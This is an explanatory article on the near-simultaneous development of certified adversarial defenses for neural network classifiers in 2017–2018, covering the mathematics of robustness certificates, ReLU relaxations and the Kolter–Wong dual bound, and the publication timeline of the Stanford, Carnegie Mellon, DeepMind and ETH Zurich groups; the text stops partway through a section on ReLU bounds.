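# The near-simultaneous emergence of certified adversarial defenses in 2017–2018

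## What is a robustness certificate, and what does it mean to train one?

A certified adversarial defense is a method of training a neural network so that a computer can prove that no small change to a given input alters the network's answer. Research groups at Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University, the AI company DeepMind and ETH Zurich published work on such proofs between October 2017 and July 2018. They used quite different mathematics, but they worked on the same problem and shared most of the definitions below.

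An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a different answer. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong.

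A proof of safety needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. Here the attacker knows everything about the network. The four groups mostly used the ℓ∞ threat model, in which each input coordinate (for images, each pixel) may change by at most a fixed amount ε, the perturbation radius. The allowed inputs fill a box around the original. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), the Stanford paper, treats this box as a common stand-in for "imperceptible" changes, which nobody has defined well. The box leaves out many changes that a person would overlook, such as a small rotation.

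A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right class, so it is negative when the right class scores higher. An input is safe if the margin stays below zero for every wrong class and every allowed perturbation. A classifier for the ten digits has nine margins to check for each input.

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average loss, a number that grows as the right class scores worse against the others. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the robust version of this goal at the center of their work:

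$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. In the inner maximization, the attacker chooses δ to make the loss as large as possible, and in the outer minimization, the trainer chooses θ to reduce that worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no allowed attack, including those not yet invented, can make the network misclassify it. The inner maximum is hard to compute because a neural network's loss can have many separate peaks inside the box, and no simple procedure is sure to find the highest.

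### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The standard attack of the period was projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at some point in the box, moves every coordinate a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the box if it has left, and repeats. A real attacker could reach any loss that PGD reaches, so the worst case is at least that bad. The error that a particular attack achieves, called the attack error, is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error.

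A certificate bounds the same quantity from above. It is a computed number that the worst-case margin cannot exceed. If the number is below zero for every wrong class, no attack within the radius can succeed. If it is above zero, nothing follows: the input may be open to attack, or the bound may simply be too loose. A method is sound if it never certifies an input that an attacker can in fact exploit. The certified error counts the test inputs that the network misclassifies or that lack a certificate, which gives

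$$\text{attack error} \;\le\; \text{worst-case error} \;\le\; \text{certified error}.$$

With ε = 0.1, the network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained on MNIST had an error of about 16% under the PGD attack and a certified error of 35%, so its true worst-case error is between the two.

The direction of the bound also matters during training. Adversarial training runs an attack on each training example and adjusts the weights to lower the loss that the attack found, so it minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that this can mislead the optimizer, because the objective can be low simply because the attack performed poorly. Suppose network A has a true worst-case loss of 1.0 and the attack finds 0.9, while network B has a true worst-case loss of 3.0 and the attack finds only 0.5. Training would favor B, even though A is more robust. An upper bound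 cannot understate B's loss in this way, since it must be at least 3.0. It can overstate the loss, however, so training may reject a robust network merely because the bound is loose there. This can reduce accuracy, but the bound never makes a network look more robust than it is.

The Stanford objection to adversarial training is weaker when the attack finds a loss close to the highest possible one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five examples and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The gap may therefore often be small for a strong attack, so the objection applies most to weak attacks. But they conceded that isolated, much higher peaks could exist, and no number of restarts can rule them out.

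### The linear classifier

For a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let $w$ be the weights of the wrong class minus the weights of the right class, so that the margin is $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. A perturbation δ changes the margin by $w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots$, one term for each coordinate. Since $\delta_j$ lies between −ε and ε, the term $w_j\delta_j$ is at most $\varepsilon|w_j|$, and the attacker gets that much by choosing $\delta_j = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$. The box lets the attacker make all these choices at once. Hence

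$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta) \;=\; f(x) + \varepsilon\sum_j |w_j| \;=\; f(x) + \varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

The worst-case margin is the nominal margin plus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weight difference $w$. If $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, the nominal margin is −1 and ε = 0.1, then the ℓ1 norm is 3.5 and the worst-case margin is −1 + 0.35 = −0.65. The input is safe because this margin is negative, and it stays safe until ε reaches 1/3.5, or about 0.29.

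The formula also shows how tiny changes can add up to a large effect. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, then moving each pixel by 0.1 can shift the margin by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9, though each pixel contributes only 0.005 on average. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this accumulation as the main cause of adversarial examples. Their linear model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under attack at ε = 0.25.

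Training against the worst case is easy here. With the logistic loss, the min–max objective for two classes becomes the average of

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,f(x) + \varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big),$$

and the inner maximization has disappeared. What remains is an ordinary minimization, hardly more expensive than normal training. The attack and the certificate also agree exactly, so neither bound has any slack. None of this was new in 2017. Kolter and Wong (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, the first version of the Carnegie Mellon paper, note that specialists in robust optimization, the study of optimization under bounded uncertainty, knew the linear result well.

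### What a hidden layer changes

A hidden layer places a nonlinear function between the input and the scores, usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If each ReLU stays active or stays inactive across the box, the network is linear there and the formula above still holds. A ReLU is unstable if its z can be either negative or positive within the box. With even one unstable ReLU, the weight vector $w$ can differ between parts of the box, and the gradient at the original input describes only the part around that input.

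A very small network is enough to show the trouble. It has two inputs, both nominally 0, and each may move anywhere between −1 and 1 (so ε = 1; these inputs are not pixels). Its single margin is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) - 2.7 .$$

At the nominal input the margin is −2.7. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable and there are four cases.

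| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Sum of the two ReLUs | Largest value in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| active | inactive | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| inactive | active | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The sum is at most 2, which it equals wherever $x_1 = 1$. The margin is therefore at most 2 − 2.7 = −0.7, so the input is robust.

Methods that take less computation can underestimate or overestimate the true worst margin. A gradient attack that starts at (−0.5, 0.1) doesn't move, because both ReLUs are inactive there and the gradient is zero, so it reports a margin of −2.7. If the constant were 1.5 instead of 2.7, the true worst margin would be +0.5 and an adversarial example would exist, but an attack from this point would still miss it. A crude upper bound overestimates the margin. Each ReLU can reach 2 by itself, so adding the two maxima gives 4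 and a margin bound of +1.3, which is sound but certifies nothing. The bound is loose because it ignores that the two ReLUs share their inputs. The first reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where the second is zero.

### Exact verification and its cost

The case table is a small example of exact verification. An exact verifier is a program that determines, given enough time, whether an adversarial example exists within the radius. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), calls such a program complete as well as sound, meaning that it never returns "unknown" or raises a false alarm. Methods that overestimate the set of possible outputs usually give up completeness for speed.

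Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, the maximization of a linear function under linear constraints, which computers can solve quickly. But *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that n ReLUs can require $2^n$ linear subproblems in the worst case. For 300 ReLUs, that is about $2\times10^{90}$.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with conditions $q_1, q_2, q_3$, a single ReLU computes

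$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if any condition holds and 0 if none does. The expression 1 − x supplies the negation of x. Add up the y values, and the total equals the number of clauses only when the assignment satisfies all of them. (Real inputs are continuous, so the full construction also has to hold them close to 0 or 1.) A fast, exact verifier for every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT fast as well.

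Practical solvers do much better than the worst case. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, sets the ReLU constraints aside at first and splits into cases only when necessary. They tested it on a network of 300 ReLUs from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, checking robustness around five inputs at several radii. Each query took between one second and about four hours.

Raghunathan and colleagues describe solvers of this family as exponential in the worst case, but nobody has proved that every exact verifier must be. Such a proof would also settle the open question of P versus NP. Until recently, many researchers would have pointed to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Fortnow adds that the new algorithm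 does not extend to NP problems in general. It also does not help in practice, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

Even the ordinary running times were too long for training. The min–max objective requires computing the inner maximum for every example in every training step. At one hour per image, a single pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take one machine almost seven years, and each change to the weights would invalidate the earlier results.

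### Training for the certificate

The way out was to put a cheap upper bound where the inner maximum stood. Certified training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\overline{L}_\varepsilon(\theta,x,y)\big], \qquad \overline{L}_\varepsilon(\theta,x,y) \;\ge\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

where the bound $\overline{L}_\varepsilon$ holds for any weights and has a gradient that training can follow. There are two ways to push it down. The weights can change so that the true worst case improves, or so that the gap between the true worst case and the bound narrows.

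The small network can illustrate the second. If we add 2 to the input of each ReLU and lower the constant from −2.7 to −6.7, both ReLUs stay active across the whole box. The margin is then $2x_1 - 2.7$, and the linear formula directly gives its worst-case value, −0.7. This is the same as before, but there are no longer four cases to check.

Experiments on MNIST supported the idea. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer against PGD. Its error under attack at ε = 0.1 was only 11%, but their certificate was far too loose to confirm that the network was robust. When they trained the same architecture on the certificate, error under attack was somewhat higher, at 16%, but the certificate guaranteed that no attack at that ε could raise the error above 35%.

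Training alone does not extend the guarantee to new inputs, so each one needs its own certificate. For an input without a label, the certificate checks whether the predicted class stays the same throughout the box around that input. If it does, an unaltered original within ε of the input would have received the same prediction. Kolter and Wong point out that this test flags every adversarial example within the radius, but also flags some harmless inputs.

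Arbitrary deep networks are hard to verify, so both groups tried to train networks that lend themselves to verification. Kolter and Wong sought classifiers that are "(relatively) *easy* to verify". Raghunathan and colleagues compared the approach to programming, where no general method can decide most properties of arbitrary programs, but people can write particular programs in a way that makes a proof possible.

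## Who published what, and in what order?

The first two papers appeared about a week apart. Raghunathan and colleagues submitted the Stanford paper to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which closed submissions on 27 October 2017. Kolter and Wong posted the first version of the Carnegie Mellon paper to the preprint server arXiv on 2 November.

By then the Stanford paper was public, though without its authors' names. ICLR collects submissions on OpenReview, a website where outsiders can read and discuss papers during review. According to ICLR's *Open Review FAQ*, written for the previous year's meeting, anybody could read a paper as soon as it was uploaded. If the rule still applied, the Stanford paper was online by 27 October. That agrees with Kolter and Wong's first version, which cites a paper "released a few days prior".

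Kolter and Wong could read about a competing method in an ICLR submission without knowing whose it was, so they could not contact the people who had written it. ICLR had introduced double-blind review for 2018, in which authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. During the review, the reference entry that OpenReview provided for citing a submission listed no authors.

The Stanford paper reached arXiv on 29 January 2018, the day ICLR was due to announce its decisions. In their final version, Raghunathan and colleagues call the Carnegie Mellon paper "parallel and independent work" and say that it appeared shortly after an initial version of their own. They also report that Kolter and Wong gave them a network, trained by the Carnegie Mellon method, for a direct comparison. The Stanford group probably contacted the Carnegie Mellon group first, since only the Carnegie Mellon paper had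 carried its authors' names in November. Kolter and Wong revised their paper on 2 March and again on 8 June 2018. Each group therefore knew of the other's work by the time it wrote its later versions, so the first versions better show what each had worked out alone.

### DeepMind and ETH Zurich

DeepMind's first paper on the subject, *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, March 2018), covered only verification, computing bounds for networks that had already been trained. It used a dual problem, a companion optimization problem in which any candidate solution gives a valid bound. Dvijotham and colleagues wrote that Kolter and Wong and the Stanford group had used the same strategy before them. The new bound was more general. It applied to any feedforward network with any activation function, whereas Kolter and Wong's required piecewise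 linear functions such as the ReLU, and the Stanford bound allowed only one hidden layer.

By the March paper, DeepMind was already close to a training method. Dvijotham and colleagues pointed out that their bound was differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so one could adjust the weights and the dual variables together, but they left this for future work. The text now in circulation seems to be a revision, so they may have added some of the citations after March.

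Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues published the training method in May, in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (2018). Four of the March paper's five authors also worked on this one. They explained that the March procedure took too much computation to run inside training, so they trained a second network to supply the dual variables. By this time the group was certainly responding to the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford papers, since it described their methods as computationally demanding and limited in the networks they could handle, and compared its results with theirs.

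ETH Zurich also published a verifier before a training method. *AI2*, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2018. It adapts abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that encloses all possible inputs in a simple geometric shape and tracks the shape through the computation. Like DeepMind's March paper, it analyzes a network without changing how the network is trained.

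The main example in the AI2 paper does not use the ℓ∞ box either. Gehr and colleagues took an image of an 8 and let an attacker brighten any of the 84 pixels already within 0.085 of full brightness, while every other pixel stayed fixed. They proved that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would classify every resulting image as an 8. This guarantee covers more than $10^{1154}$ images, but not an attacker who darkens a bright pixel or changes a dark one.

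Three of the AI2 authors, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), turned the approach into a training method in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held from 10 to 15 July 2018. They cite both the Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford work.

The dates for ETH are conference dates, so they are a poor guide to when the work began. Reviewers must have read both ETH papers well before the meetings, while DeepMind's papers could go online as soon as they were finished. The ICML website has two abstracts for the ETH training paper. In the talk's abstract, Mirman and colleagues report that their networks have improved accuracy. The poster's abstract omits this, so they evidently revised the text at some stage. DeepMind's training paper was public about two months before the ICML meeting, but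 it doesn't follow that DeepMind had the idea first.

| Date | Group | Document | Subject | Cites Stanford or Carnegie Mellon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2017 | Stanford | Anonymous ICLR submission | Training | Not applicable |
| 2 November 2017 | Carnegie Mellon | First version | Training | Stanford, as an anonymous paper |
| 29 January 2018 | Stanford | arXiv version | Training | Carnegie Mellon (final version) |
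| 2 March 2018 | Carnegie Mellon | First revision | Training | – |
| March 2018 | DeepMind | *A Dual Approach* | Verification | Both |
| May 2018 | ETH Zurich | *AI2* | Verification | Neither (poster abstract) |
| May 2018 | DeepMind | *Training Verified Learners* | Training | Both |
| 8 June 2018 | Carnegie Mellon | Second revision | Training | – |
| July 2018 | ETH Zurich | *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation* | Training | Both |

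### Which groups worked independently?

The Stanford and Carnegie Mellon groups worked independently. Their statements support this, but the dates are stronger evidence. At most a week or so passed between the release of the Stanford submission and the first Carnegie Mellon version, which is far too little time to derive a new bound, write the software, train the networks and write the paper. Stanford could not have drawn on the Carnegie Mellon paper, which came out after the ICLR deadline. The mathematics also differs. Stanford solved one semidefinite program (an optimization over matrices) for each pair of classes, whatever the input, while Carnegie Mellon used a separate linear program for every data point. One group could still have picked up a hint from the other in a conversation or talk before October, but nothing in the papers suggests it.

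DeepMind's March paper appeared more than four months after the first Carnegie Mellon version. In it, Dvijotham and colleagues treat both earlier papers as prior work and do not claim to have reached the strategy separately. They also prove that for ReLU networks their dual problem is equivalent to the dual of a linear program that Ehlers published in 2017, and they note that Kolter and Wong used the same program. Some of the DeepMind work may have begun before November, but on the public evidence it extended an approach that the team had already seen in print.

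ETH's verifier probably had a separate origin. Its central idea comes from program analysis research dating back to 1977, independent of the other groups' work. The twenty references in the AI2 poster abstract include neither the Stanford nor the Carnegie Mellon paper, but this is only weak evidence that the ETH group didn't know of them. The reference list gives the adversarial training paper by Mądry and colleagues as an ICLR 2018 publication, which suggests that someone was still editing the list after the decisions of 29 January, when both papers were easy to find. The ETH group may have known of them and considered training methods irrelevant to a two-page abstract about a verifier.

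The source of ETH's idea of training for verifiability is less clear. Mirman and colleagues knew both earlier training papers by the time they published, so they may have taken the idea from those. But it could also have come from work on AI2. When Gehr and colleagues ran AI2 on networks trained with several existing defenses, they found that some were much easier to verify than others. Seeing that training affects verifiability might well lead a researcher to train for it directly. The citations are compatible with both accounts.

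DeepMind and ETH seem to have developed their verifiers separately during overlapping periods, with little sign that either borrowed from the other. In the introduction to their March paper, Dvijotham and colleagues discuss verifiers based on constraint solvers and integer programming, but not abstract interpretation. The AI2 poster abstract cites no DeepMind work on verification.

"Near-simultaneous" therefore describes two different events. In the autumn of 2017, two groups independently invented certified training against ℓ∞ perturbations. In the spring and summer of 2018, two more groups turned their own verifiers into training methods, and both already had the earlier papers when they published.

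### Earlier and neighboring guarantees

Work on provable robustness predates October 2017. Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford cite a 2016 method by Bastani and others that produced certificates with a manageable amount of computation, but only when the network is linear across the whole box around an input. This condition did not hold for the networks and radii that the Stanford group studied.

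Hein and Andriushchenko came closer in May 2017, with *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. Their guarantee rests on the gradient of the margin $f$, which gives the rate at which the margin changes as the input moves. If the attacker can move the input by a distance of at most $r$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le r} f(x+\delta) \;\le\; f(x) + r \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le r} \|\nabla f(x+\delta)\|_q , \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

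Here the $p$-norm measures the perturbation, and the matching $q$-norm measures the gradient. The inequality limits the rise in the margin to the distance times the steepest slope anywhere in the allowed region. A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so with $p=\infty$ and $q=1$ the right-hand side becomes the exact formula from the previous section. Dvijotham and colleagues describe that linear calculation as the starting point for both Hein and Andriushchenko's method and the Stanford method.

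The steepest slope is hard to find. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Hein and Andriushchenko showed how to bound it efficiently for $p=2$, where the perturbation is measured by straight-line distance and the allowed region is a ball instead of a box. Hein and Andriushchenko studied kernel methods (an older family of classifiers) and networks with one hidden layer, and also trained with a penalty derived from their analysis.

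An ℓ2 guarantee implies an ℓ∞ guarantee, but with a much smaller radius. The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains a box of radius ε in $d$ dimensions has radius $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, the distance from the center to a corner. For an MNIST image, $d = 784$ and $\sqrt d = 28$. To cover the box at ε = 0.1, the ℓ2 guarantee must hold throughout a ball of radius 2.8, most of which lies outside the box.

The example network from the previous section shows the effect with only two inputs. Its box has radius 1, so the surrounding ball has radius $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The steepest slope in the ball has length 2, so the bound on the margin is −2.7 + 2 × 1.41, or about +0.13. The input gets no certificate, although its true worst margin in the box is −0.7. A better ℓ2 bound would not help, because the margin really is +0.13 at the point (1.41, 0), which is in the ball but outside the box.

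Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi released *Certifiable Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* in October 2017, the same month as the Stanford submission, and ICLR accepted it too. According to the technology site Packt Hub, they used distributionally robust optimization to guarantee performance under adversarial perturbations. Here the attacker may shift the whole data distribution by a limited total amount, and the guarantee bounds the average loss on the shifted data.

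That guarantee is trainable, but it applies to the average over the data, not to any particular image. The limit on the attacker's changes is also an average. An attacker could leave nine images untouched and use the whole allowed change on the tenth, and the average loss might stay within the bound even though the tenth image was misclassified. An ℓ∞ certificate applies to each image separately.

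Early in 2018, Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues took a third approach in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. They borrowed the mathematics of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a published statistic, and treated pixels somewhat like people's records. Their defense, PixelDP, adds random noise inside the network and averages its output over many runs, so that a small change to the input can shift the average only slightly.

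The method requires little knowledge of the network's internal structure, so it could handle Google's Inception, a large ImageNet photograph classifier. The other certified defenses of the time could not handle networks that large. But the guarantee applies to the averaged, noisy classifier, and it holds with high probability instead of certainty because the average has to be estimated from a finite number of runs. The method also suits ℓ2 perturbations better than ℓ∞ ones, so the factor of $\sqrt d$ returns. Lecuyer and colleagues call certified defenses a recent development, so they knew that others had already published some.

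### The claims to be first

Several of these papers claim priority, and the claims mostly hold because each is narrower than it sounds. Raghunathan and colleagues say they are the first, along with Kolter and Wong, to demonstrate a "certifiable, trainable, and scalable method" of defense on two-layer networks (one hidden layer and an output layer). That restriction describes Stanford's method but understates Carnegie Mellon's, which already worked on a four-layer convolutional network. The sentence also omits the threat model. Five months earlier, Hein and Andriushchenko had an efficient guarantee for networks with one hidden layer and a training method designed with it in mind. Stanford's claim is sound for the ℓ∞ perturbations the paper studies, but it would be doubtful for adversarial perturbations in general.

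The abstract of the Carnegie Mellon paper reports a convolutional MNIST classifier with a certified error below 5.8% at ε = 0.1, but it does not claim to be first.

Gehr and colleagues call AI2 "the first sound and scalable analyzer for deep neural networks" and write that no existing sound analyzer handles convolutional networks. But Kolter and Wong had published sound bounds for a convolutional network in November 2017, six months before the AI2 presentation. Read broadly, the statement about convolutional networks was therefore out of date by the time of the conference. The claim is easier to defend if "analyzer" means a general tool for networks that other people have trained. AI2 ran on networks with as many as 53,000 neurons and handled max pooling, a common type of layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Kolter and Wong's bound was of little use on networks that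 had not been trained for it, as Raghunathan and colleagues found when they tried it.

In May 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind announced the first known verifiably robust networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes that is considerably harder than MNIST. They qualified this claim with "to the best of our knowledge", and later in the paper they speak of the first *nontrivial* verified accuracy bounds. The qualification was needed because the current text of their March paper already reports verified error bounds on CIFAR-10 and calls them state of the art. The May paper's advance was a network trained to be verifiable, with a bound that guaranteed a meaningful level of accuracy.

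Lecuyer and colleagues claim the first certified defense that both scales to networks of ImageNet size and applies to any type of model. This does not conflict with the Stanford or Carnegie Mellon claims, since neither of those methods could do either. Their claim depends on accepting a guarantee about a randomized classifier as a certificate, which none of the four groups meant by the word.

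## How did the Carnegie Mellon method turn a linear program into a training loss?

Kolter and Wong began with the set of all outputs that an attacker can produce. Each allowed perturbation δ of an input x yields one vector of class scores, $f_\theta(x+\delta)$, and together these vectors form the set

$$\mathcal{Z}_\varepsilon(x) = \{\, f_\theta(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\},$$

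which they call the adversarial polytope. The input is safe if the right class has the highest score at every point of this set.

The adversarial polytope is hard to search because it is usually not convex. A linear function is easy to maximize over a convex set, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside the set. Kolter and Wong therefore enclosed the polytope in a larger convex set and searched that instead. This is a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every solution of the original and more. If no wrong class scores highest anywhere in the larger set, none does in the polytope. But if one does, the result is inconclusive, because that point may not correspond to any real input.

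### A triangle for each unstable ReLU

Only the ReLUs spoil convexity, since a linear layer turns one convex set into another. Suppose that the input $\hat z$ of some ReLU stays between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u over the whole box. A stable ReLU (u ≤ 0 or ℓ ≥ 0) is already linear. An unstable ReLU has ℓ < 0 < u, and its possible pairs of input and output, $(\hat z, z)$, lie on a line with a bend at the origin. Three linear inequalities enclose that line in a triangle:

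$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

The triangle has corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), and is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph between ℓ and u. The error is largest at $\hat z = 0$, where the real ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows any value up to $-u\ell/(u-\ell)$. This maximum error is 1 when ℓ = −2 and u = 2, but only 0.1 when ℓ = −0.2 and u = 0.2. The relaxation therefore adds little error when a ReLU's input can vary only slightly.

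Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, had already used the triangle's three inequalities inside an exact verifier. That verifier searches through combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and the triangles let it rule out many combinations with a single linear program. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), this relaxation is tighter than the one in Reluplex. Kolter and Wong used the triangles without the search, which made their method faster but incomplete.

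### One linear program for each wrong class

Let $z_1$ be the perturbed input and $\hat z_k$ the vector of class scores, with weight matrices $W_i$ and constant terms (biases) $b_i$ in between. Let c be a vector with 1 in the place of one wrong class, −1 in the place of the right class and 0 elsewhere, so that $c^\top \hat z_k$ is the margin. The relaxed problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & c^\top \hat z_k\\
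\text{subject to}\quad & \|z_1 - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\\
& \hat z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i \quad (i=1,\dots,k-1),\\
& \text{the triangle inequalities for each unstable ReLU,}\\
& z = 0 \ \text{or}\ z=\hat z \ \text{for each stable one.}
\end{aligned}
$$

Everything here is linear. If the maximum is below zero for every choice of wrong class, the input has its certificate.

In the example network from the first section, both ReLUs have ℓ = −2 and u = 2, so the upper edge of each triangle has slope 1/2. Adding the two upper edges gives

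$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+2)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2+2) \;=\; x_1+2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The margin bound is 3 − 2.7 = 0.3, so certification fails even though the true worst margin is −0.7. The linear program reaches its maximum at the input (1, 0), where it allows each ReLU to output 1.5 although the real output is 1. The bound of 0.3 is still tighter than the crude bound of 1.3, which treated the two ReLUs as unrelated. In the linear program, the upper edges preserve each ReLU's dependence on the inputs, so the $x_2$ terms cancel.

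Solving these linear programs during training would have been far too slow. Kolter and Wong's MNIST network has 4,804 ReLUs, so each program has more than 10,000 variables. Each of the 60,000 training images needs one program for each of its nine wrong classes, so one pass through the data would require solving 540,000 programs, plus any work to find ℓ and u.

### The dual as a backward pass

Every linear program has a dual problem. If the program maximizes a quantity, multiplying each constraint by a suitable number (nonnegative for an inequality) and adding the results gives a constant upper bound on that quantity. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the smallest bound. Every bound obtained this way is valid, and the smallest equals the maximum of the original program. The calculation for the example network was already a dual argument, since it added the two upper edges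 and then used the constraint $x_1 \le 1$.

In a deeper network, the same argument starts at the scores and works back toward the input. Suppose that the output z of an unstable ReLU appears in the margin with coefficient $\hat\nu$. If the coefficient is positive, we need an upper limit on z, and the upper edge of the triangle supplies one. If it is negative, we need a lower limit. Any blend of z ≥ 0 and z ≥ $\hat z$ will do, which means z ≥ α$\hat z$ for some α between 0 and 1. With $s = u/(u-\ell)$ for the slope of the upper edge,

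$$
\hat\nu z \;\le\;
\begin{cases}
s\hat\nu\,\hat z - s\ell\,\hat\nu & \text{if } \hat\nu \ge 0,\\
\alpha\hat\nu\,\hat z & \text{if } \hat\nu < 0.
\end{cases}
$$

In both cases a multiple of the ReLU's input, sometimes with a constant added, has replaced its output. That input is a linear function of the layer before, so the substitution can continue. Written for whole layers, it starts from $\nu_k = c$ and computes $\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$, then scales each entry:

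$$
\nu_{ij} =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if the ReLU is always inactive,}\\
\hat\nu_{ij} & \text{if it is always active,}\\
s_{ij}\hat\nu_{ij} & \text{if it is unstable and } \hat\nu_{ij}\ge 0,\\
\alpha_{ij}\hat\nu_{ij} & \text{if it is unstable and } \hat\nu_{ij}<0.
\end{cases}
$$

At the input only a linear function remains, and the formula for the linear classifier gives its maximum over the box. Collecting the constants along the way yields the certificate:

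$$
\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} c^\top f_\theta(x+\delta) \;\le\; x^\top\hat\nu_1 + \varepsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;-\; \sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\ \sum_{j\ \text{unstable}} \ell_{ij}\max(0,\nu_{ij}).
$$

The first three terms are what a purely linear network would give. The last is the price of the triangles. It is never negative, because each $\ell_{ij}$ in it is below zero. (Kolter and Wong write the whole expression with the signs reversed, as a lower bound on the lead of the right class.)

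The dual calculation is almost the same as backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training. Both start at the output and multiply by the transposed weight matrices. At each ReLU, backpropagation multiplies by 1 if the ReLU is active and by 0 if it is not. The dual calculation does the same at stable ReLUs but multiplies by a fraction at unstable ones. Kolter and Wong could therefore treat the dual as a second neural network that shares its weights with the original, and run it with standard deep learning software.

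The α values are the only free variables left, and a solver could tune them to get the tightest bound. Kolter and Wong instead set every α to s = u/(u−ℓ), the slope of the triangle's upper edge. This is always between 0 and 1, so the bound remains valid, though it may be looser than the linear program's maximum. An unstable ReLU now multiplies its coefficient by the same fraction whether that coefficient is positive or negative, which makes the whole backward pass linear in c. The line $z = s\hat z$ replaces the two lower edges of the triangle, so the ReLU lies in a strip between two parallel lines.

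For the example network, both ReLU outputs enter the margin with coefficient 1. Halving these gives $\nu_2 = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and passing the result back through the first layer gives $\hat\nu_1 = (1, 0)$. The nominal input is zero, so the certificate is 0 + 1 − 2.7 + 2 = 0.3, as before. No coefficient is negative, so α does not affect the bound, and an LP solver would not have found a better one. The gap between the certificate and the true worst-case margin comes entirely from the triangle relaxation of the ReLUs.

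### Where ℓ and u come from

The triangles require bounds on the input of every ReLU. In the first hidden layer these are exact, because the inputs of those ReLUs are linear functions of x. For neuron j, with $w_j$ for its row of weights, they are

$$w_j^\top x + b_j \pm \varepsilon\|w_j\|_1 .$$

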